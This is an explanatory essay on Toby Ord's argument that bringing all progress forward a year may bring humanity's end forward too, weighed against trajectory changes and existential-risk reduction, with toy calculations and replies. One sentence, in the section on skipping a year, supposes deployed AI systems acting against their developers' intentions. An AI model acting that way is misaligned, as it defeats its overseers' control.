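# Toby Ord's "On the Value of Advancing Progress": speeding up the future versus changing its course

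## What does Ord argue about bringing all progress forward by a year?

Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* is a short essay, dated 29 June 2024, about whether humanity gains in the long run if all of its progress arrives a year sooner. Ord is a philosopher and a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to its profile *Dr Toby Ord*. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate to effective charities, and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. He posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 July 2024, and readers soon raised objections. His chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2025) gives the mathematics behind the essay. It is part of a volume on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh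 heavily in what people do now.

Ord's essay addresses two movements that often argue with each other. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them worry about existential risk. People in progress studies want to understand what drives progress in science, technology and the economy, and usually want more of it. In Collier and Crawford's dialogue *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier traces both movements to the same social scene, "California techies crossed with wonky economists". Ord has ties to both movements. He calls himself an advocate for progress and says he finds his own conclusion troubling.

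### The case for going faster

Ord examines an argument that starts from history. Advances in science, technology and values have made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous, though with many ups and downs, so a graph of quality of life over time mostly slopes upward. The argument then supposes a short burst of faster progress that puts everything a year ahead of where it would have been, including science, the economy, population, culture and moral norms. Ord expects this lead to last after the burst ends, because no field has run ahead of the others and so none has to wait for the rest to catch up.

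In the chapter, Ord defines a *trajectory* as the curve showing how much value humanity realises at each moment from now until its end. The curve's height at any time is humanity's *instantaneous value*, measured in value per year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. The height could stand for quality of life, for example, or total happiness minus suffering. Benefits count when people enjoy them. In a forum discussion of the chapter under the heading *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord gave the example of a stable utopia founded a hundred years from now. Founding it would be immensely important, but its value belongs on the curve in the years when people live in it.

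An *advancement* shifts the whole future curve to an earlier date. In Tremlett's (2025) *Summary thread* for the volume's contributors, Ord described a one-year advancement as humanity reaching each later milestone a year sooner.

If quality of life is rising, a world that is a year ahead is better off each year. In 2059, for example, it would have the quality of life otherwise reached in 2060, and the same goes for the years after. Ord does not dismiss the argument as impatience because, if it is right, the future would contain more good, rather than the same good sooner.

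### Two ways for the future to end

The curve has to stop somewhere, and Ord's objection concerns what happens there.

Suppose first that humanity ends on a date that faster progress does not change, which economists would call an exogenous end. Ord's examples are the sun burning out, a supervolcanic eruption and an asteroid impact. If all progress comes a year earlier, the asteroid still hits on the same day, but civilisation is a year further along in its development. It has spent one year less at roughly today's quality of life and one year more at the final quality, which could be much higher, so the case for advancing progress still holds.

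An endogenous end comes sooner if progress comes sooner. Ord imagines a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to get, that leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. His other examples of such an end are nuclear war itself, running out of resources prematurely, and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. If all progress came a year earlier, the fatal discovery would too. Humanity would again spend a year less at today's level, but would get no extra year at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

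In a made-up example, humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15, and a sixth year would have been worth 6. If all progress comes a year earlier and the end date stays fixed, the five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If the end also comes a year earlier, only four years remain, worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Those four years are better by 4 units in total, but the fifth year, worth 5, is lost. However steeply value rises from year to year, the net loss equals the value of the year humanity skipped, which here is the first year, worth 1 unit.

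Ord says that an advancement with an endogenous end lowers both total and average quality of life, but he averages over the whole period up to the original end date, including the empty year. If the average covers only the years in which anyone is alive, it rises from 3 to 3.5 in the toy future. Someone who cares only about that kind of average could welcome the earlier end. Ord responds that the value of progress then depends on population ethics, which compares futures containing different people and different numbers of them, and is about as contentious as human extinction.

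The album image also depends on the skipped track being a good one. One forum reader suggested that the suffering of animals on factory farms currently outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming. If both are true, humanity should want to skip the current year, even if that means an earlier end. Ord accepted the logic but noted that it is very different from the case that advocates of progress usually make.

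Extinction is the clearest example, but not the only one. A global totalitarian regime might permanently keep quality of life below today's level. In that case, the question is whether faster progress would make the regime take over sooner.

### What Ord leaves open

Ord declines to say which kind of ending is more likely, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad. He argues that the usual case for it is incomplete. Historians have shown in detail that progress has so far improved people's lives on average, but their evidence, such as data on life expectancy since 1800, doesn't show whether the same progress is also bringing humanity's end closer.

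Ord compares the default path with the same path shifted a year earlier, and he does not recommend halting progress. A world that stopped progressing altogether could be worse than either path, even if progress eventually brings about humanity's end. Ord also says his argument does not directly undermine the case for protecting progress where it is fragile.

Advocates might still argue that progress makes the future longer by bringing forward technologies that protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord finds the idea intriguing but sees little natural risk to remove. Humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries, and he infers from the fossil record that the risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century. The larger risks seem to come from progress itself.

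Ord is also unpersuaded by the argument that the world is more stable when the economy grows at a steady 3 to 5% a year. He says this may well be true, but it would make faster growth good when the rate is 2% and possibly bad when it is 5%, and the question about humanity's end would remain. He considers advancing some fields relative to others a different policy from advancing progress as a whole.

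### Endless futures and impatience

Ord first blames economists' models for their failure to notice this. Many of the models assume that progress continues forever, so there is always more of it to bring forward. He likens this to a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. People in each year enjoy the benefits that would have come a year later, and because there is no last generation, nobody ever goes without. If there is a last generation, it has no later year to draw on, and its loss is made up only if the end is exogenous, which leaves room for one more year of value, and not if it is endogenous.

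The other assumption responsible is pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. The two assumptions go together naturally, because an endless stream of value can add up to infinity unless later value counts for less. Some economists, including Tjalling Koopmans, have suggested discounting for that reason alone. Ord avoids the problem in his chapter by considering only futures of finite length.

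Ord's argument assumes a zero discount rate, as one reader suspected when the essay was discussed on the Progress Forum, and he defends this assumption in the chapter. He says economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and because a dollar does less for the richer people of the future, but these reasons do not apply to value itself. People might also simply prefer to have value sooner, but experiments suggest that they are roughly indifferent to timing when they choose on behalf of others, such as their children or future generations. Ord adds that there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live.

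A second reader on the same forum thought that the discount rate should be at least slightly above zero, since nobody knows how long humanity will last. This is a separate issue. Ord agrees that humanity's chance of still existing falls over time, but he would model that chance explicitly and let people's choices change it. An economist who applies a fixed yearly discount for the risk of extinction assumes that faster progress does not change that risk, which is the point in dispute.

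Ord argues that the case for progress is different and weaker for someone who holds a pure time preference. If the end is endogenous, an advancement still destroys more value than it creates. It can count as good only because the loss falls on people so far in the future that the discount gives them almost no weight. He describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

How much discounting reduces the loss depends on when humanity ends. At 1% a year, a loss 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of its size, while a loss 50 years from now still counts for about 60%. So a defender of discounting has to accept that the last generations matter very little and believe that they are a long way off. For anyone who expects a dangerous technology within decades, a 1% rate gives little reason to dismiss the loss.

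### Does a year's lead last?

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a different objection. If the end is endogenous, an advancement does a little good every year, perhaps for billions of years, and then a great deal of harm at the end. Grilo could not see how anything done today could have such an effect. Where researchers can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, he expects those effects to fade to nothing within a few centuries at most.

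Ord replied with an example in which humanity had in 999 everything it actually had in 1000, with the world otherwise exactly the same. He argued that 2025's technology would then surely have arrived in 2024, and that anyone who disagrees needs to explain what erased the lead. In his view, quality of life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has developed by then, not on the date, and an advancement means civilisation reaches each stage of development earlier. Ord agreed that global health programmes are unlikely to have large permanent effects, but he does not count them as attempts to advance progress. He thinks a lead is more likely to last if it is broad or in a field that drives the others, and if it pushes the frontier forward instead of helping some places catch up.

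Another reader supported Ord by showing that random noise alone would not cancel the effect. If progress varies unpredictably and the chance of extinction in any year depends only on how far progress has got, the expected value of the future is what people enjoy before reaching the next level of progress plus what follows from there. A jump straight to that level loses the first part. The reader added that humanity must be nearly certain to reach the next level anyway, because otherwise the jump could be worth making to ensure that it gets there.

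Grilo granted that Ord's conclusions follow from the hypothetical, but he denied that anything real resembles it and called the scenario unfalsifiable. Ord partly concedes the point. In the forum comments, he considered James Clerk Maxwell, whose work underlies the modern theory of electromagnetism. Without Maxwell, someone else would probably have made the same discoveries later, and the discoveries that build on them would have been delayed too. Ord doubts that the difference Maxwell made will reach zero until people have discovered practically everything that builds on electromagnetism, but he allows that it could easily shrink over time. He would welcome more attempts to measure such effects.

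*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) uses standard economic models of fertility to study a related question, how world population responds to a disaster. If a disaster destroys people and capital in the same proportion, and natural resources do not limit population, then population stays permanently below the path it would have followed. This is because parents' choices depend on wages and wealth per person, which have not changed. Recovery is certain only in the Malthusian model, in which a fixed supply of resources caps the population and a disaster leaves more for each survivor. These models describe population after a loss, so they support Ord only by analogy. But they suggest that if something could erase a year's lead, it might be a limit outside the system that stays fixed while everything inside it moves.

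A forum reader suggested that progress itself might face such limits. Civilisation may have to wait for a particular star to explode before it can run some experiment, or for the universe to cool. Ord agreed that events with fixed dates could turn out to be very important. Grilo would need to show that such events can return a whole civilisation to its old schedule. The fading effects of health programmes are poor evidence for this, because the programmes never moved the whole civilisation ahead. Ord would need to identify a real effort that puts every field ahead together and keeps it there, even though other people would soon have made most of the same discoveries.

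If Grilo is right, Ord's worry may disappear. In the chapter, Ord finds that if the lead runs out before humanity does, the kind of ending humanity faces no longer matters. The advancement is then worth having as long as life is better when the lead runs out than it is today. But if the lead takes three centuries to run out and a fatal invention is due in fifty years, most of the lead will remain when the invention comes, so it will come early.

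## How much is a year's advance worth compared with changing the future's course?

Even a lasting advance has to be weighed against other things people could do for the long-term future. Some of those would change where civilisation is going rather than how soon it gets there. The philosopher Nick Beckstead calls this a *trajectory change*. Ord's chapter compares advances and trajectory changes by how much area each adds or removes under the curve.

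Nobody knows what the curve looks like, so Ord picks changes whose value hardly depends on its detailed shape. He shifts the curve to the left, squeezes it sideways, raises it by a fixed amount or stretches it upwards. Real efforts usually mix these changes, but the value of each pure case is easy to calculate.

### What the framework assumes

Measuring value as an area makes sense only if value can be at least roughly added up and each piece of it belongs to a date. Many ethical theories meet both conditions, including the total view, which sums everyone's wellbeing, and a view that sums each year's average wellbeing. A view based on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of one more happy person in 2100 would depend on how people fared in the Bronze Age. The framework also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as rules that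 nobody may break.

*Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Ord and other contributors to the volume assume a single scale for comparing futures. The essay draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. This is a bigger problem for some of Ord's results than for others, because we need a precise scale to say whether a year's advance is worth more than permanently saving a species, but not to see that a future is worse for losing one good year.

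Ord considers only futures that end, so he can treat their length as a variable and ask which benefits grow as the future gets longer.

### Deriving the value of an advancement

The comparison depends mainly on four quantities. P is the current value per year, F is the value per year at the end, M is the mean value per year from now until the end, and T is the number of years left, so the whole future is worth M × T.

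To value an advancement of *d* years, Ord splits the default future into A, the next *d* years, and B, everything after that until humanity ends. He then adds C, the *d* years that would have followed if humanity had not ended when it did. The default future is worth A + B. An advancement skips A. If the end date stays fixed, humanity gets B + C, so the change is worth C − A. If the end also comes *d* years sooner, humanity gets only B, so the change is worth −A.

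For a short advancement, A is roughly P × *d* and C is roughly F × *d*. That gives two formulas:

- Exogenous end: (F − P) × *d*
- Endogenous end: −P × *d*

In the earlier five-year example, A was worth 1 and C was worth 6, which gives the same +5 and −1. When value changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates of A and C are accurate to within 5% for an advancement of up to a year. Ord thinks moving all of civilisation ahead by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone now alive, so even very effective projects would probably gain only days.

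Neither formula contains T. A permanent lead makes every year of a rising future better, but each year gains only the difference between itself and the next. When those differences are added up, the years in the middle cancel out, and only the first and last remain. An advancement is therefore worth no more in a billion-year future than in a million-year one, unless humanity also reaches greater heights in the extra time. If humanity's last years are worse than today, F is smaller than P and an advancement does harm even when the end date is fixed.

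The formulas also cover delays, for which *d* is negative. A short delay is good in almost exactly the cases where a short advancement is bad.

### The other changes, with numbers

Suppose that value rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 per year over 1,000 years. The mean is 5.5 per year, so the whole future is worth 5,500. Advancing progress by one year is worth +9 if the end date stays fixed (an exogenous end) and −1 if the end also comes a year earlier (an endogenous end).

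A *speed-up*, in Ord's strict sense, permanently raises the pace of progress. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so its lead keeps growing. In the example, humanity gets through its original 1,000 years of development in about 990. If the end date is fixed, it spends the remaining ten years or so at the final level of 10. These replace about ten average years worth 5.5 each, for a net gain of about 45 units. If the end comes at the same stage of development as before, humanity passes through every level but spends less time at each, losing about ten average years, or 54 units.

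A *gain* raises value by a fixed amount in every future year. Saving a species or a work of art might be a gain, if such things are worth a certain amount for each year they exist. A permanent gain of 0.01 per year is worth 10 units over 1,000 years. An *enhancement* raises value by a fixed proportion in every future year. Better health for everyone who will ever live could be an enhancement, as could better values that guided people from then on. Making every year 1% better is worth 55 units.

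Ord simplifies existential risk by supposing that the danger comes right away and that a catastrophe would leave a future worth nothing. If it left a tenth of the value, preventing it would be worth only 10% less. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies that chance by 81/80, or 1.0125, which on his formula is worth 1.25% of the whole future, or about 69 units.

Ord's formula gives 69 as the value of raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, but the true increase is 55. A future worth 5,500 has an expected value of 4,400 at an 80% chance of survival and 4,455 at 81%. The formula gives a higher figure because it leaves out the 80% chance that there is a future at all. It leaves the same factor out of every other entry, so the ranking doesn't change. With the factor included, the enhancement is worth 44 and the one-year advancement 7.2.

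The table gives each formula and its value in the example. The next column shows the values for a future ten times longer at the same heights. The last column shows them for a 1,000-year future in which value climbs to 100 instead of 10.

| Change | Formula | 1,000 years, rising to 10 | 10,000 years, rising to 10 | 1,000 years, rising to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, exogenous end | (F − P) × *d* | +9 | +9 | +99 |
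| One-year advancement, endogenous end | −P × *d* | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, exogenous end (*s* = 1.01) | (F − M) × (1 − 1/*s*) × T | +45 | +446 | +490 |
| 1% speed-up, endogenous end (*s* = 1.01) | −M × (1 − 1/*s*) × T | −54 | −545 | −500 |
| Gain of *g* = 0.01 per year | *g* × T | +10 | +100 | +10 |
| 1% enhancement (*k* = 1.01) | (*k* − 1) × M × T | +55 | +550 | +505 |
| Survival raised from 80% to 81% (*r* = 1.0125) | (*r* − 1) × M × T | +69 | +688 | +631 |

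Only an advancement's value stays the same when the future gets longer. If the future gets better instead, the value of a gain stays the same, as does the loss from an advancement that also brings humanity's end forward (an endogenous end). The value of speed-ups, enhancements and survival increases in both cases.

The difference could be enormous, because the future may be far longer and better than in the example. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years, that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion, and that the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets. He thinks there could be a billion future centuries, each on average a billion times as valuable as this one. Both factors multiply the value of the whole future, but only one of them multiplies the value of an advancement.

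Comparing two changes often comes down to comparing percentages. If the end date is fixed, an advancement is worth more than a gain when the time advanced is a larger share of humanity's remaining time than the gain is of the gap between present and final value. In the example, one year is 0.1% of the remaining time and 0.01 is about 0.11% of the gap, so the gain is worth slightly more, by a ratio of 10 to 9. When an enhancement is compared with a gain, the length of the future cancels out, which is useful because it is one of the things people know least about.

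### A year's lead or a safer century?

Ord is most interested in comparing advancements with reducing existential risk. He supposes that humanity spends most of its future at a high plateau, so the mean value is close to the difference between final and present value. If the end date is fixed, an advancement is then better only if its length, as a share of humanity's remaining time, is greater than the proportion by which reducing risk raises the chance of survival. For a million-year future, advancing everything by one year is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, and in the forum discussion he guessed that small groups of people had already done it.

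*An animated introduction to longtermism feat Robert Miles* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as advancing technology by 10 million years. Ord's rule gives roughly the same answer for a future of a billion years, since 10 million years is 1% of that.

The comparison is less lopsided if the future is short. In the 1,000-year example, advancing progress by one year is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to about 80.13%, an increase that a small group could easily fail to achieve. Ord also values risk reduction as if humanity were sure to get its full span after surviving the present danger. If another danger follows soon after, surviving this one is worth less.

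An advancement could also be worth much more if value grew exponentially until the end. If value rises by 2% every year, being a year ahead makes every year 2% better, so the advancement acts like an enhancement. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for very long. If people eventually spread through space, physical limits suggest that their resources would grow with the volume they occupy, which increases with the cube of time.

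The philosopher William MacAskill replied that exponential growth might matter even if it is very unlikely. A future in which it continued would be so much more valuable than the others that it could account for most of the expected value. MacAskill said he hated this argument because it makes everything depend on tiny probabilities. Ord had no principled answer to it but was not inclined to follow it either.

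Space settlement is a more concrete case in which a year's delay would lose a share of the whole future, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* puts the permanent loss from each year's delay in setting out at about one part in five billion. A forum commentary on that chapter argues that this loss belongs with the changes that grow with both height and duration, because it permanently shrinks the resource base. That seems right, but the share is tiny. Ord has equated a year's advance with a one-in-five-billion reduction in existential risk, which sounds much easier to achieve. MacAskill estimated a loss of about a millionth per year if alien civilisations are also expanding and claim whatever humanity reaches late. Ord thought this would require them to be much closer together than he expects. Even at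 a millionth, a year's advance in space settlement would only match the one-in-a-million improvement in survival.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

The table compares each change with a world in which nobody ever makes it, but often someone else would have made it later. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably just brought forward a faster pace that humanity would have reached anyway, which is an advancement rather than a speed-up. Ord finds the industrial revolution less clear, because scholars disagree about whether it would have happened anyway. People invented the phonetic alphabet only once, so it may have been a real speed-up.

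MacAskill was surprised that Ord took speed-ups seriously. He argued that value will at some point stop rising or reach a limit on how fast it can rise, and that after that an apparent speed-up is just a lead of fixed size. Ord replied that it would still be a speed-up, though one that adds value only before the plateau, and that he wasn't especially excited about pursuing speed-ups. His reply concedes most of what matters in practice. In the worked example, the benefit is +45 only if the faster pace lasts for all 1,000 years. If the pace returns to normal after the first century, humanity is left one year ahead, and the benefit falls to just under +9.

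The same test applies to gains. A scientific discovery that someone else would have made a decade later improves only that decade, apart from any lead it gives to later work. Saving something irreplaceable meets the test more easily. MacAskill gave the example of pandas, which perhaps one in a billion future people would pay a dollar to see. That benefit grows with the population, so it is a very small enhancement rather than a gain. If the species also has value in itself, saving it may provide a gain as well.

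MacAskill argues that if we don't make an enhancement, later generations may not make it either, because they may not want to. He imagines one society run by hedonists, who care about pleasure, and another run by people who care about satisfying preferences. Even if the hedonists produce more value, members of the other society have no reason to switch if they don't want to, so whichever group gains control early could make a lasting difference.

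Ord agreed that such lock-in would make a change permanent, but he said that locking in a mistaken moral system forever might count as an existential catastrophe. He suggested looking for cases that are smaller or only partly locked in. The line between existential catastrophes and other permanent changes is unclear here, but this has little effect on the arithmetic because both multiply the value of the whole future.

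Existential risk reduction has an advantage on this test because an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible.

### Peaks and plateaus

Ord's basic formula depends heavily on the value of humanity's final years, which could come after a long decline. Suppose the value of each year climbs from 1 to 10 and then sinks to 2 before a fixed end. A permanent one-year advancement is worth only +1, because humanity replaces a year at 1 with a year at 2. If the advancement lasts only until the peak, humanity spends the extra year at 10 instead, and the advancement is worth +9.

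A temporary lead is worth the time gained multiplied by the difference between the height of the value curve when the lead runs out and its height today. In the straight-line example, a lead that vanishes after 500 years, when value has reached 5.5, is worth +4.5. A temporary lead is therefore most valuable if it lasts exactly until the peak. Ord's example is a civilisation that reaches its full scale sooner but still winds down on the original schedule as the stars burn out. He adds that leads may be more likely to be temporary because a temporary lead can be better than a permanent one.

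Years before Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress matters little for the very long term because it must eventually end. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as modern society. Since that seems impossible, quality of life will level off at some point, and people living after that would be no better off for having reached that level earlier. Christiano wrote that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would happen 100 years sooner.

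Ord replied that this is a different argument from his. A plateau limits the value of an advancement, but the limit may be very high, because one more year of a civilisation spread across billions of billions of worlds would be worth a great deal. In Ord's view, the plateau is a reason to prioritise reducing existential risk over advancing progress, but not a reason to think progress is harmful. Whether progress is harmful depends on whether it also brings humanity's end forward.

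The example illustrates both points if value climbs to 10 over 1,000 years and then plateaus until the millionth year. With a fixed end date, the advancement is still worth +9, all of it gained during the climb. The whole future is now worth almost 10 million units, so raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth about 125,000 on Ord's formula. Christiano is right that the year's advance hardly matters by comparison, but it still has positive value. If the plateau instead ends a year early because progress came a year early, the advancement is worth −1, as before.

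### If the present is worse than nothing

All these results assume that the present is good. The forum reader who thought that factory farming currently outweighs the good in human lives was in effect making P negative. If P is −1, then −P × *d* is positive, and a one-year advancement is worth +1 with an endogenous end, or +11 with a fixed end and a final value of 10. This works only if the curve includes animals, and Ord's chapter says that counting their wellbeing would mean adjusting what the curve represents.

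When the end is endogenous, a speed-up shortens the good years along with the bad ones, so it is worth having only if the future as a whole is bad, not just the present. If the whole future is bad, a gain still helps, but raising the chance of survival does harm. So does an enhancement in the strict sense, because it multiplies a negative total.

The reader was less sure what to conclude if the end date is fixed. In that case, skipping the present year helps only if the present year is worse than the extra year at the end. Progress can increase or reduce factory farming, since larger and richer populations may want more meat, while better alternatives and political campaigns could lower the number of farmed animals.

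## What if we do not know how humanity will end?

Nobody knows whether faster progress would make humanity end sooner. But the gain if the end date is fixed may be much larger than the loss if the end comes sooner, so even a modest chance of a fixed date could make an advancement worthwhile.

### The break-even chance

Let *p* be the probability that the end is exogenous. An advancement of *d* years is worth (F − P) × *d* if the end is exogenous and −P × *d* if it is endogenous, where P and F are again the value of a year now and at the end. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives an expected value of

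(*p* × F − P) × *d*

Humanity loses the value of the present year, P, either way, but gains an extra year at the end, worth F, only with probability *p*. The advancement is therefore good in expectation when *p* is greater than P/F.

Ord notes in a footnote that if final years are ten times as good as present ones, the chance of an exogenous end only has to be above 10% for advancing progress to have positive expected value. He thinks this is a promising way to defend advancing progress. If final years were only twice as good, the chance would have to be above 50%.

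Ord adds that the end may be partly exogenous and partly endogenous. If a year's advance brings the end forward by six months, for example, humanity loses one present year and gains half a final year. The advance is then good if final years are more than twice as good as present ones.

The rule gives a stranger result when F is very large. If final years were a billion times as good as present ones, the rule would require a chance of only slightly over one in a billion. This is a bet on a tiny probability, like MacAskill's argument about exponential growth.

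*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack essay replying to Ord, supports speeding up progress for a related reason. It argues that if humanity destroys itself, it will probably do so early, before it has spread far through space, and while power is concentrated and people have poor judgement about their own inventions. Worlds in which humanity lasts until an outside event ends it are probably much more valuable. If both kinds of world are equally likely, people should therefore do what works best in the more valuable kind, which is to speed up progress.

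But an advancement adds only one final year, however long the future lasts. The essay's point about space supports its conclusion, because a larger civilisation can produce more value each year, but its point about lasting longer supports it only if value keeps rising in the extra time.

It also makes no difference how good the self-destroying worlds are, since they lose only the present year to an advancement. This affects a counterexample that the essay raises against itself, in which endogenous endings are 15 times as likely as exogenous ones, but exogenous worlds hold ten times as much value. The essay concludes that people should then slow down. Odds of 15 to 1 put *p* at about 6%. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, *p* would have to exceed 10% for an advancement to be worth having, so slowing down is right. If they are 100 times as good, *p* only has to exceed 1%,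 so the advancement is worth having.

### Skipping a year and its risk

In practice, humanity faces some danger every year rather than a fixed end date. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given survival so far. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For example, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a hazard of 1% a month, which totals 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of about 11%.

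A *survival curve* shows the chance that humanity still exists at each date. Ord names three ways a one-year advance could affect these curves.

Advancing progress by a year might leave the survival curve unchanged. Humanity would then be just as likely to exist in 2100, but if it did, it would be a year more advanced. This is the exogenous end with an uncertain date, and the earlier formula still works if F stands for the average value of humanity's last year, weighted by the probability of each end date.

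The survival curve might instead shift a year earlier, which corresponds to an endogenous end. The chance of reaching 2099 then equals what the chance of reaching 2100 would have been without the advance. Humanity skips a year but still faces that year's risk, all at once. The advance is worth −P.

Or the hazard curve might shift a year earlier. Next year's dangers arrive now, but humanity never faces this year's dangers at all.

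Ord links the last two possibilities to a distinction made by Bostrom. *Transition risk* comes from taking a step, such as developing a technology, and doesn't depend on how long people wait before taking it. An advance brings the step forward without making it safer, so the survival curve shifts. *State risk* builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as a nuclear standoff. An advance shortens that time, so the hazard curve shifts. Gan applies the distinction to AI. The longer a system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, whereas the risk from training a stronger system depends on how much stronger it is. Slower development therefore increases the risk from systems in use but doesn't change the risk from training.

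To find out when an advance is good under state risk, let *h* be this year's hazard and V the expected value of the whole future, allowing for every risk ahead. Let V₁ be the expected value of the future for a humanity that has reached next year's stage of development. Then

V = P + (1 − *h*) × V₁

An advance takes humanity straight to V₁, so it is worth V₁ − V. Substituting for V₁ gives (*h* × V − P) / (1 − *h*). This is positive when *h* × V is greater than P, that is, when the year's risk times the value of the whole future exceeds the value of the year.

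Suppose that this year's risk is 1 in 1,000, all of it state risk, and that the future is worth 10,000 present years. Skipping the year saves an expected 10 present years of value and loses 1, so the advance is worth about +9. If the risk were all transition risk, the advance would be worth −1. If only a tenth were state risk, the advance would roughly break even.

This condition means that, under state risk, an advance is good if humanity's prospects are better than an endless continuation of the present, and bad if they are worse. If today's quality of life and today's risk both lasted for ever, the future would be worth P/*h*, which is 1,000 present years in the example, and an advance would be worth nothing. A future worth 10,000 present years could mean that life soon becomes ten times as good while the risk stays at 1 in 1,000, or that life stays the same while the risk soon falls to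 1 in 10,000.

Ord's example of a fatal invention is a special case because nothing threatens humanity until the invention arrives. The year that the advance skips is therefore safe, so *h* is zero and the loss from the advance is P whichever curve shifts.

This also exposes a gap in the forum reader's defence of Ord. The reader's model is a Markov process, in which only the present level of progress affects what happens next, so all of its risk is state risk. The reader thought that a jump to the next level would still do harm as long as humanity was almost certain to get there anyway.

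In the example, the chance of getting there is 99.9%, and the conclusion still fails. The future after the jump is worth 9,999 divided by 0.999, or about 10,009, which is more than the original 10,000. For the jump to be harmful, the chance of not getting there has to be smaller than the skipped year's share of the whole future. That share is 1 in 10,000 here, and would be one in a million for a future worth a million present years.

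Grilo objected that real progress doesn't jump, but the conclusion fails without jumps too. If humanity gets through a stage in half the time, it loses half of the stage's value and avoids half of its state risk, so the comparison has the same result.

### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the most developed case for acceleration on safety grounds. They start with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Some levels are more dangerous than others, perhaps because people can engineer viruses but can't yet detect them quickly. Total risk is the area under the hazard curve, and the probability of survival is e raised to minus that area.

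A leap from one level of technology to a higher one removes a section of the hazard curve and moves everything after it earlier. If the higher level is more dangerous, the hazard rate jumps, and people alive at the time may think the leap has made survival less likely. In this model they would be wrong, because the same dangers were coming anyway and humanity has spent less time exposed to them. Stopping is the worst choice, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever and a catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

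The first model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. In their second model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption does less for them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Some have found a similar pattern in models of pollution. Expecting faster growth also helps, because a better future is worth more protection now.

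Survival is possible in this model only if a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of a further dollar of consumption by more than 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5%, a central estimate in macroeconomics. They also assume that a society could reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year in 2024 and starts to fall around 2049. The probability of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%, and a ten-year leap forward raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In Ord's terms, humanity gives up ten years to make the rest of its future about 1.1% more likely, which is worth doing if that future is worth more than about 900 present years. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They chose the date of the turning point partly to make the graph clear, and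 the simulated society makes no sacrifices for safety until then.

Transition risk is different. If the future holds a fixed series of risky experiments, each equally dangerous whenever it happens, bringing them forward leaves the total risk unchanged. Acceleration therefore has no effect for Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who measure survival, but it still matters for Ord. If one of the experiments destroys humanity, it does so a year sooner, so humanity loses a year. If humanity survives them all and lasts until a natural end with a fixed date, it gains a final year. The break-even rule applies again, with *p* as the chance of surviving the experiments. At 65%, acceleration breaks even if final years are only about 1.5 times as good as present ones.

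Faster progress may also mean running more experiments at once, which could make each of them more dangerous. Safety policy can offset this, since people have more reason to take precautions when several dangers coincide, and some precautions cover them all. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same however many biological experiments it protects against. The cost of safety equipment rises with the number of laboratories if each must buy its own, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates the savings from shared precautions. They conclude that the effect of acceleration on transition risk is ambiguous.

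In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk. They find that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high", whereas earlier studies assumed that stagnation was perfectly safe. Below the safest rate, faster growth lets people consume more without adding to total risk.

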